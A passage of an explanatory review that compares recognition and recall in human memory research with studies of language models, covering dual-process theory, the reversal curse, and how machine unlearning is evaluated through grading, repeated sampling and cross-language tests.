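In his 1994 experiments, Yonelinas examined the shape of the curve, but he also estimated recollection separately and used the estimate to predict the slope. Participants saw two lists of words, one after the other. In the test, they had to say "yes" to words from one list and "no" to new words and words from the other list.

If people are told to accept only words from List 1, both recollection and familiarity lead them to accept a List 1 word. If they are told to accept only words from List 2, familiarity can still lead them to accept the List 1 word, but recollecting that it came from List 1 makes them reject it. Let *R* be the probability that they recollect the word came from List 1, and *f* the probability that it feels familiar enough to accept. They then accept it with probability *R* + (1 − *R*)*f* in the first test and (1 − *R*)*f* in the second, so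 subtracting the second from the first gives *R*.

In the first experiment, Yonelinas and five graduate students each completed six sessions. When the lists had 10 words, participants accepted 78 per cent of words from the right list and 22 per cent from the wrong one, so *R* was 0.56. With 30-word lists, the figures were 70 and 30 per cent, and *R* fell to 0.40. Yonelinas then predicted the slopes from these estimates. In a later experiment with 16 undergraduates, he varied study time instead, showing pairs of words for one or three seconds.

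| Condition | *R* | *f* | Predicted slope | Observed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word lists | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 30-word lists | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Pairs shown for 1 second | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Pairs shown for 3 seconds | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Shortening the lists and lengthening study time both improved memory, but shorter lists made the curve more lopsided, while longer study left its slope almost unchanged. The dual-process model explains the difference, because shorter lists mainly increased recollection, while longer study increased both recollection and familiarity. The unequal-variance model can match each slope with a suitable σ, but it doesn't predict the value of σ.

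Sorting words by list forces people to recollect, which they might not do in an ordinary test. In another experiment, Yonelinas therefore sometimes asked only whether a word had been on either list. The two kinds of question gave almost identical slopes. Both were 0.53 for short lists, and they were 0.71 and 0.69 for long ones.

The estimates of recollection are less secure than the close predictions suggest. They assume that recollection and familiarity are independent, which Balota calls controversial. They also miss any recollection that doesn't identify the list. Someone may remember coughing when they saw a word, for example, but that won't help them choose between List 1 and List 2. List length may also have affected familiarity more than the table shows, because people called more new words old after long lists (14 per cent) than after short ones (9 per cent). The average rates imply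 that the *d*′ of familiarity fell from about 1.34 after short lists to 1.08 after long ones.

### Does recollection need a process of its own?

Wixted (2007), in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory*, argued for a continuous account in which recollection and familiarity both exist and people draw on both in every decision, rather than on one or the other. Wixted and Stretch (2004) had proposed this in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*. If the two processes combine into one overall strength, and study adds different amounts of each to different items, old items will vary more in strength than new ones. The unequal-variance signal-detection model can therefore describe a memory with two processes. Wixted (2007) acknowledged that this model and Yonelinas's both fit the ROC curve accurately, and that only Yonelinas's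 gives separate estimates of recollection and familiarity. But he found that studies comparing the models directly almost unanimously favoured signal detection.

Parks and Yonelinas (2007) replied in the same issue with *Moving beyond pure signal-detection models*, and Yonelinas and colleagues set out the wider evidence in 2010. Some of that evidence comes from tests in which people study word pairs and later tell intact pairs from rearranged ones. Every word in the test is familiar, so familiarity should help little. The dual-process model predicts that recollection will dominate and that the ROC curve will be straighter than usual. Yonelinas reported such curves in 1997, and more than 50 published experiments have since found flattened curves in these tests or in tests of memory for where or how people encountered an item.

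These curves usually still bend a little, which critics count against the model. Yonelinas and colleagues reply that familiarity can help if people merge two words into a single idea, such as "cloud-lawn" for a yard used for watching the sky. Experiments that encourage merging produce more curved ROCs. But nobody can directly measure how far a person has merged a pair, so the reply makes the model harder to refute.

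People with amnesia provide another test, because patients with damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus, often lose recollection but keep much of their familiarity. Their ROC curves are symmetrical. Healthy people's curves stay lopsided even when shorter study time lowers their scores to the patients' level, so poor memory alone doesn't explain the symmetry. Yonelinas and colleagues concede, though, that a supporter of the unequal-variance model could read the result in much the same way, as the loss of whatever makes old items vary more.

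Data on forgetting can likewise be interpreted in two ways. In *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures*, Laming (2021) analysed the ratings of 33 Cambridge students who had seen 1,000 pictures and took ten tests over the next four months. Their curves became less lopsided over time. Laming fitted the curves with the unequal-variance model, but attributed the asymmetry to old pictures for which people had retrieved a matching image, and likened this to a high threshold for recognition.

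Part of the argument concerns what a threshold means. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* opposes the view that recollection either happens or doesn't, with no degrees between. Yonelinas called recollection "all-or-none" in 1994, but the 2010 paper explains that people can recollect more or less about an item, and that the model requires only that recollection sometimes fails completely. It also reports that the threshold pattern breaks down when studied items are very alike, as with 200 photographs of similar suburban houses. Onyper and colleagues (2010) rejected both standard models as general accounts and proposed one in which the strength of recollection varies.

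Direct comparisons have continued to give conflicting results. Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009) found that the unequal-variance model gave the best account of old/new and two-option tests taken together. Dobbins (2023), in *Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry*, asked people to pick the new item out of three, a task for which the models make opposite predictions. If old items vary widely in strength, some will seem weaker than the new one, so greater variance should make people worse at the task. More recollection should make them better, because they can rule out any item they recollect. The dual-process predictions held in two experiments, and Dobbins concluded that the findings invalidate the unequal-variance model.

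Other models based on strength alone would still be possible. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* replaces the normal distribution with a skewed one. Moving this distribution along the scale produces a lopsided ROC without recollection or extra variance. People may also differ in how they do the task. According to *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, a 2010 analysis of individual participants concluded that some relied on continuous strength alone, while others also used a process that either succeeds or fails.

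The case for two kinds of memory does not depend on ROC curves. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell point out in *Recognition Memory* that time pressure impairs memory for how items go together more than memory for single items, but that memory for single items fades faster over short delays. Memory strength alone does not easily explain both results. Researchers have not settled how the two kinds of memory combine in a decision, or whether a lopsided curve measures recollection. A z-ROC slope below 1 is therefore weak evidence of recollection by itself, in both people and language models.

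### Measuring recognition without settling the dispute

Anyone who only wants to know which of two groups remembers more can avoid most of this argument. Brady and colleagues advise against simple old/new tests and recommend two-option forced choice as the default. Converting forced-choice scores from percentages into *d*′ changes the size of a difference between groups, but not which group did better. If a study has to present items one at a time, Brady and colleagues advise collecting confidence ratings and analysing the ROC curve. If the data contain only old/new answers, they recommend reporting hit and false-alarm rates, using *d*′ and checking whether other measures agree.

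Research on police line-ups shows how the wrong measure can mislead. For decades, studies seemed to find that witnesses were more accurate when they saw faces one at a time instead of all together, and many police departments changed their procedures. The studies had divided hits by false alarms, a ratio that tends to rise when witnesses become more cautious, even if their memory is no better. Later studies using ROC curves found that showing all the faces together worked, if anything, better.

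In forced-choice tests, some people favour the left-hand option or answer before they have looked at both, so Brady and colleagues advise placing the old item equally often on each side and checking the answers for bias. The score also depends on the wrong option, since it is easier to tell a studied boat from a car than from a similar boat. Averaging ROC curves across people who use the rating scale differently can produce a curve lower than any individual's, so they recommend calculating a separate curve for each person where possible.

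Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell generally prefer ROC curves to forced choice, because curves of different shapes can have the same area. Two groups might both choose correctly 83 per cent of the time, one through frequent recollection and the other through strong familiarity, and forced choice would not reveal the difference. This matters more to a psychologist studying how people recognise things than to a tester who needs to know only whether any memory remains. For the tester, a forced-choice score reliably above chance is enough, provided that people couldn't have worked out the answers some other way.

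## Do ordinary language models recognise facts they cannot recall?

People and ordinary language models can recognise some facts they can't recall, even when nobody has tried to remove them. So if an unlearned model picks the right answer from four options but can't produce it unaided, unlearning may not be the reason. To conclude that unlearning suppressed the fact, a tester needs to know how large the gap between recognition and recall was before unlearning.

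### Facts that models hold but do not produce

Calderon and colleagues, the source of the Oasis example, measured the gap with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and then answered them using Google Search, and the researchers dropped any fact whose questions turned out to have more than one good answer. One of the remaining facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

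| Questions | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Passage | The opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off before Paterson's name or ending in a question about it |
| 2 | Direct, open | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? |
| 2 | Reverse, open | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
| 4 | Multiple choice | The direct and reverse questions again, each with four options |

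Direct questions ask for the part of the fact that comes second in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions ask for the part that comes first. A model counts as encoding a fact if it usually passes at least one of the passage tasks, and as knowing it if it usually answers all four open questions correctly.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. For each question, they collected eight answers with thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers, and eight without. They used only the answers without thinking to measure encoding, because a model that reasons might work out a fact it hasn't encoded. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, about 4.5 million in all. GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2 per cent of a sample of 4,160.

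| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

The first three columns of figures cover encoded facts. The table leaves out the few cases, at most 1 per cent for these models, in which a model failed both passage tasks but knew the fact with thinking.

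Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26 per cent of all the facts despite having encoded them, and for GPT-5 this share was 34 per cent. Both companies have since released newer models. Results from the Gemma models, which differ mainly in size, suggest that increasing size alone won't enable models to recall everything they encode. The largest encoded far more facts than the smallest, but it also had more facts that it encoded and could not recall.

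Part of the gap comes from these definitions, because a model that reliably answers three of the four open questions still counts as failing to recall. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that the passage did not reveal.

The failures were more common for facts from obscure pages, however. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of those from popular pages and 63.3 per cent of those from obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues also compared formal and conversational versions of the questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording.

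An unlearned model's failures therefore can't all be attributed to unlearning. Suppose a model encodes 100 facts in a forget set and fails to recall 26 of them before unlearning and 60 afterwards, but still recognises 90 of the 100. Unlearning didn't cause the 26 earlier failures, so a tester who looked only at the later results could overestimate how many facts it suppressed.

### The reversal curse

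Many of these failures depend on the direction of the question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for 30 others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

When the description had come first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of prompts containing the description, and the right description for 0.1 per cent of prompts containing the name. When the name had come first, it gave the right description for 50 per cent of prompts containing the name, and the right name for 0 per cent of prompts containing the description. In this second case, the model also made the right name no more probable after the description than a random name from the training data,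 so a cloze probe that scores candidates by probability would have missed these facts too.

The same thing seems to happen with real people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

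A fair test also needs a question that correctly reverses the fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid one. For example, many films may have premiered at the same festival, so asking which film premiered there has no single answer. In such cases, WikiProfile's reverse questions add a detail, like the film's director.

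Calderon and colleagues found a much milder version of the curse. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent in the direct form and 74 per cent in reverse. With four options to choose from, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Simple guessing can't explain many of these successes, because the researchers asked each question eight times and moved the right answer around. A model guessing afresh each time would have about a 3 per cent chance of being right more than half the time. A model might still use other knowledge to rule out some of the wrong options.

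Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a model could also recognise the answer without any stored link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. A multiple-choice question about the club includes the band's name among its options, so the model can start from Oasis, retrieve the Boardwalk in the direction it learned, and match it to the question.

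Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found evidence that models do something like this. They trained six chat models on the same invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Test | Name first in training | Description first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Open: give the description | 94.4% | 4.9% |
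| Open: give the name | 2.7% | 86.1% |
| Multiple choice: pick the description | 71.8% | 28.1% |
| Multiple choice: pick the name | 78.3% | 31.4% |

When the name had come before the description in training, the model could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but it could often recognise it, picking the right name from four options 78.3 per cent of the time. When the description had come first, the model produced the right name 86.1 per cent of the time but picked it from four options only 31.4 per cent of the time, little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The other five models showed the same pattern.

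The multiple-choice version includes the whole open question, but the models seem not to benefit from that cue. When Lin and colleagues asked four models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with a name, often one from the options. A model that had learned to get from descriptions to names, but not from names to descriptions, retrieved nothing useful from those names. For example, one model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed the underwater symphony "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose Pendleton.

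Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger model, Llama 3 70B Instruct. But all of these models learned invented facts in extra training after pretraining, so the reversal may be less extreme for facts that appeared many times in pretraining. Still, a recognition probe can miss a fact that a recall probe finds. A tester who gave only multiple-choice questions to the model that chose Pendleton would have concluded that it had never learned who composed the symphony.

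Other training methods can teach a model to answer in reverse, but the model may still store the two directions separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of each statement as well as to predict the next word. On the celebrity facts, one model answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions correctly and another answered 45 per cent. Both scored zero if training never required them to predict the name. The activations for a fact remained far from those for its reverse, and a linear classifier found no consistent step from one to the other. The models therefore seem to store the two directions separately, although a linear test could have missed a more complicated link. If unlearning can remove one direction and leave the other, testers need to ask in both.

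### What thinking recovers

Models can often recover a fact if they think first. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to think recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but did not know without thinking, compared with at most about 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which left a difference of two points between the two scores.

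Thinking made the models trained to do it more consistent, so luck alone does not explain their improvement. If thinking only made a model's answers more varied, the model would be more likely to get at least one of its eight attempts right, but it would not become more consistent. Variety may explain most of the effect in the smaller Gemma models, which had no such training and thought only because the prompt told them to. Thinking made them more likely to give at least one right answer but less likely to be right every time.

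A model can also infer an answer, for example by working out the Oasis fact from other facts about Manchester's clubs and bands. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely than retrieval, because each question concerns a single fact and thinking helped far more with encoded facts. The second reason is only partly convincing, since a model that lacks a fact will often also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Those related facts may well remain after unlearning. If a model names Oasis only after thinking, the tester needs to know how often a reference model never trained on the fact would do so with the same amount of thinking.

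### Recognition comes earlier and lasts longer

Studies of finished models can't show how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. Orhan (2023) controlled this in an early experiment, reported in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*. The experiment further trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing each sentence one to three times.

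To test recognition, Orhan paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the model as correct if it assigned the studied sentence a higher probability. To test recall, he gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and compared its continuation with the original. After one exposure, almost all the models recognised nearly every sentence, even when the alternative differed by only one word. They needed about three exposures to recall the sentences almost perfectly.

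Orhan then trained one model, GPT-J-6B, on news articles for up to 100,000 further updates. Its recall of the original sentences dropped steeply within about ten updates and then declined slowly, while its recognition mostly persisted. The contrast was sharpest for sequences of random words. After about ten updates, the model recalled these no better than chance, but it still assigned higher probabilities to the sequences it had been trained on than to new ones. This forgetting was a side effect of the further training. However, continuing a text word for word is a strict test, and a model might have lost the exact words but kept some of the content.

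Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked about facts instead of exact sentences and used newer models. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, which the models could not have known beforehand. One was that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They asked each model for the cure, and separately asked it to judge whether each of two answers, one right and one wrong, was correct. A model that accepts every answer scores 50 per cent on these judgements, because half the answers are wrong.

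All the models learned to judge the answers before they learned to produce them. At some points in training, their judgements were well above chance while almost none of their open answers were right. Training on unrelated facts then sharply reduced the accuracy of their open answers. Their judgements got worse more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answers in the training sentences and trained the models again. When asked an open question, the models gave only the new answer, but they accepted both the new answer and the old one as correct. A tester who used only the open question would have thought the old fact was gone, although the training included no statement that it was wrong.

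The frontier models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed similar gaps for stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 per cent of the time. It accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time, for an average of 84 per cent. Judgements are easier to guess than scores, and a model that knew half of the scores perfectly and guessed about the rest would average 75 per cent. Only 9 of the 34 points between recall and recognition are therefore evidence of extra knowledge. The result for the invented facts is stronger, because the models recognised answers there even though they could produce almost none.

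More reasoning did not improve the frontier models' open answers, which seems to conflict with the findings of Calderon and colleagues. However, Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while the GPT 5.4 figures above already include a little reasoning. Reasoning may also help less with the score of a game than with a fact about a band, because a score has few associations that could help a model recall it.

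### Do models' ROC curves show recollection?

Some researchers have also applied mathematical models of human recognition to language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted one of these, the unequal-variance signal detection model, to three language models. He gave each model 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is.

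The models answered the questions, and Cacioli used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as a measure of strength. A right answer above a given cut-off counted as a hit, and a wrong answer above it counted as a false alarm. For 2,000 of the questions, he also asked the models to choose from four options. The table shows the results at a temperature of 1 for one of his two sets of questions. Its third column gives sensitivity as a version of *d*′ that allows for unequal spreads.

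| Model | z-ROC slope | Sensitivity from answer probabilities | Correct with four options | *d*′ with four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.63 | 1.39 | 97.5% | 3.31 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.57 | 1.97 | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.78 | 1.45 | 80.4% | 1.91 |

Cacioli reports slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 across the whole study. Human slopes are often 0.7 to 0.8, and Yonelinas attributes such slopes to recollection. Language models might therefore recollect as well, though similar slopes do not establish this.

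But a slope below 1 is not evidence of recollection here, because the curves compare different things. In a human recognition test, the experimenter decides which items are old and which are new before anyone responds. Cacioli sorted the models' answers into right and wrong after the models had given them, and nothing in the test depended on whether a fact had appeared in a model's training data. The slope means that the probabilities of right answers vary more than those of wrong ones. Cacioli suggests that this is because some right answers rest on strong knowledge and others on barely enough.

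The large gap between the two sensitivities has similar causes. The four-option test compares a right answer with wrong answers to the same question, while the curve compares right answers to some questions with wrong answers to others, and the model gave those wrong answers a high probability. When Cacioli compared the probability of correct answers with that of the models' own mistakes, sensitivity was close to zero in most conditions. It was between 1.7 and 3.4 when the comparison used randomly chosen wrong answers.

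The automatic scoring also marked many right answers as wrong, which made the two groups less distinct. With four options, the two instruction-tuned models did so well that small differences in accuracy produced large differences in *d*′. Mistral's sensitivity from answer probabilities is also unreliable, and falls to about 1.5 when the data are grouped differently.

These curves could be a misleading measure of knowledge. When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2, Llama 3 8B Base got fewer questions right, with accuracy on one set falling from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent. But its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86, even though the model had learned nothing, because the extra randomness spread the probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart.

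### Where the comparison with human memory stops

A test closer to those used for human recognition would compare items that a model has seen with similar items that it has not, as Orhan's paired sentences did. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) used the old/new test itself. GPT-4.1 was given a list of object–location pairs in its prompt, then asked about those pairs and about new combinations of the same words. When each word belonged to only one pair, the hit rate was 97 per cent and the false-alarm rate was 17 per cent. When each belonged to 20 pairs, the false-alarm rate was 53 per cent, although the hit rate of 99 per cent would, on its own, have suggested a slight improvement in memory.

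This pattern resembles familiarity, since the new combinations were made of words the model had seen many times. But the list was still in the prompt during the test, so GPT-4.1 could draw on it directly. Knowledge removal targets information stored in a model's parameters, and results for information in the prompt may not apply there. Cao and colleagues also warn that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, because incompatible theories can predict the same results.

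Other papers use terms from research on human memory but do not measure recall and recognition. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) uses "familiarity" to mean a quick search through stored notes about a user, in a system that personalises answers. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) compares its method to directed forgetting in people. Such comparisons may help engineers design systems, but they are not evidence that a language model has two kinds of memory.

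No published study appears to have fitted the dual-process model to an unlearned language model, so nobody knows whether unlearning reduces something like recollection while sparing something like familiarity. It is also unclear what recollection would mean for a language model. A person who recollects an item can say where or when they met it, but a model that correctly names Oasis usually gives no sign of remembering a particular document that contained the fact.

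## What does it show when a model no longer generates the answer?

A tester has to decide what counts as answering "Oasis" to the Boardwalk question before concluding that an unlearned model has stopped doing so. Models rarely reply with a single word, and may instead write a whole sentence, hedge between two bands or answer "I don't know".

### How testers score the answers

Overlap measures count the words that a response shares with the correct answer. ROUGE-L, which many unlearning benchmarks use, finds the longest series of words that appear in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. Recall is the length of this series divided by the length of the correct answer, and precision is its length divided by the length of the response. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the two.

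A wrong answer can score high on a measure of word overlap. If the correct answer is "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" and the model writes "Blur played their first gig at the Boardwalk", seven of the eight words match, so the model scores 0.88 despite naming the wrong band. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in TOFU, where the correct answers are full sentences and only a few words of each contain the fact to be forgotten. Overlap measures can also give a low score to a correct answer that is worded differently. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores zero for answering "soccer" when the expected answer is "association football".

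Even a fair score is hard to interpret without a baseline. When Lee and colleagues tested models in MUSE on the BBC articles to be removed, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100, and a reference model that had never trained on those articles scored 33.1. Gradient ascent and NPO, used without any safeguard for other knowledge, both reduced the score to 0. But they also reduced the score on questions about the retained articles from 55.2 to 0, so these models had lost the ability to answer questions at all.

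Other measures are meant to compare meanings. An entailment model is a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it can identify "soccer" and "association football" as the same answer. It usually answers only yes or no, so it can miss a partly correct answer. Many researchers now use a large language model as the grader. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) instructs its grader to count a fact as remembered if the response contains the correct answer, and as forgotten if the response lacks it or is wrong. Qian and colleagues tell their grader to accept any response that contains the correct answer anywhere. This rule catches an answer buried in a long explanation, but taken literally it would also accept a response that listed several candidates, such as Blur, Oasis and Pulp.

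A yes-or-no verdict on whether the correct answer appeared does not distinguish between a refusal, a wrong answer and gibberish. Some unlearning methods are designed to produce refusals. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the correct answer. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments, a model unlearned with NPO answered open questions with gibberish, and the grader recorded no leakage. Testers therefore need to report what the model wrote, not only that the correct answer was missing.

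### Why one answer is weak evidence

Most unlearning benchmarks collect a single response to each question by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces the same text every time. Chatbots in ordinary use usually choose tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that after unlearning a model answers "Blur" 60 per cent of the time and "Oasis" 5 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding will give "Blur" however often the tester asks. If the tester samples *n* responses instead, and the model gives the true answer with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing it at least once is

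1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

Longer answers can reappear in the same way. Reisizadeh and colleagues show a case where greedy decoding never selected the first token of a forgotten answer. When sampling selected that token, the model generated the rest with high confidence.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed judging unlearning from the whole distribution of a model's responses. A tester can't list every possible response, but can sample some and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next one will leak the answer. If none of *n* samples leaks, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. After 50 samples without a leak, the limit is still 5.8 per cent, and it takes 299 to bring it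 below 1 per cent.

They applied this method to a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove all knowledge of Harry Potter. They counted a response as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. The unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38 per cent of the questions, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10 per cent, though the actual rates are probably lower because an upper limit includes an allowance for chance.

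For scores that vary by degrees, such as ROUGE, Scholten and colleagues put an upper bound on the probability that a response will score above a chosen level. They take the share of sampled responses above that level and add a margin of √(ln(1/α) / (2*n*)), where α is the accepted risk of error and *n* is the number of responses. With 1,024 responses and a 5 per cent risk, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. They sampled 1,024 responses to a single TOFU question from models unlearned in different ways. Some pairs of models had identical greedy scores but clearly different ranges of sampled scores. Across the benchmark, the average sampled score for gradient ascent matched its greedy score, so greedy decoding measured this model's typical response correctly and missed only how much the responses varied.

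Sampling also gives a model more chances to guess. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several models which number would replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. The answer, 669, comes from a BBC article in MUSE. A reference model never trained on the article gave an irrelevant greedy response, but 669 appeared among its 64 samples too.

A larger test used 200 sampled responses to each TOFU question to estimate how often at least one of *k* responses would imply the correct answer. The models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, sampled at temperature 1.

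| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 32 responses | 128 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Never-trained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

Only 12.3 points of NPO's 74.5 per cent suggest residual knowledge, because the reference scored 62.2 per cent without having learned anything about these authors. With a single response the difference was 3.7 points, so most of it appeared only with repeated sampling. BLUR-NPO scored below the reference throughout, so this test gives no sign that it left knowledge behind. Reisizadeh and colleagues present RULE's near-zero scores as a success, which they are if the aim is that the model should never state the facts,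 but a model that had never been trained on facts about these authors would guess correctly far more often.

Sampling settings also matter. Many systems use top-p sampling, which chooses each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set *p* to 0.2 on TOFU, extra responses revealed little more, even at a temperature of 1, because the model could no longer choose improbable tokens.

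A developer can reduce leaks without removing any knowledge. Scholten and colleagues suggest training the model to vary its answers less on the forget set. This makes the model less likely to reveal a hidden answer, but a model that always answers "Blur" may still hold the Oasis fact. Their limits on leakage also apply only to the questions the tester sampled, and the same model may respond differently to another question about the same fact.

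### Changing the language

In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested whether forgetting carries over from one language to another. They used TOFU's invented authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They made the model unlearn 20 of the 200 authors in one language, then tested it in the others.

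They did not score generated answers. Their measure was TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probability that a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a right one. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios differ from those of the never-trained reference, and the model passes if the p-value is above 0.1. Before unlearning, Llama 3's p-values were below 10⁻¹¹ in every language. These are its p-values afterwards:

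| Language of the test | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 (pass) | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 (pass) | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 (pass) | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.154 (pass) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 (pass) | 0.090 |

After unlearning the authors in Hindi, the model would have passed a test in Hindi but failed one in English. Changing only the script also changed the result. After unlearning in English, the model passed in Hindi written in Latin letters but failed in Hindi's own script. Bilingual reviewers approved more than 93 per cent of the translations they sampled in each language, so mistranslation is unlikely to explain much of these differences.

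A model can also fail this test because it is badly damaged, even if it did not keep the facts. A low p-value shows only that the model differs from the reference. Gradient ascent left Llama 3 with a general ability score of zero, and its p-value in English was about 10⁻²². Unlearning in English also lowered the model's general score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so some of the difference in Hindi may come from damage.

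Xiang and colleagues measured how unlearning affected generated answers, which were graded by a multilingual entailment model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU authors in one of five languages, made it unlearn two of them in one language, and then asked about those two in all five. They repeated the unlearning with five random pairs of authors. Before unlearning, the model taught in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about these authors. That score fell by 90 points when the model unlearned them in English, but by only 17 points when it did so in German and 7 in Chinese. The 7-point drop could be due to chance.

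A model may fail questions in a new language without any unlearning, so such questions are not automatically a better test. Before unlearning, the model taught in English scored only 11 on German questions. When Xiang and colleagues told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. Evidently it could recall most of the facts when asked in German but failed to express them in German. A tester who saw only the low German score might have concluded that the model had never learned them.

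Unlearning in one language can nevertheless lower a model's score in another. The model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Whether a question works as a cue seems to depend on how well it matches the way the model learned the fact. Encoding specificity in people is similar, although the similarity does not establish a common cause.

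### Aliases and composed questions

A tester can also keep the question in the same language but ask for the answer through different facts. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for facts about well-known people and turned its answers into a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact. They then wrote questions that follow one, two or three links. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" uses one link. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist was Jack Torrance?" uses two, because the model has to connect Torrance to *The Shining* and *The Shining* to Stephen King. Researchers call questions with more than one link multi-hop questions.

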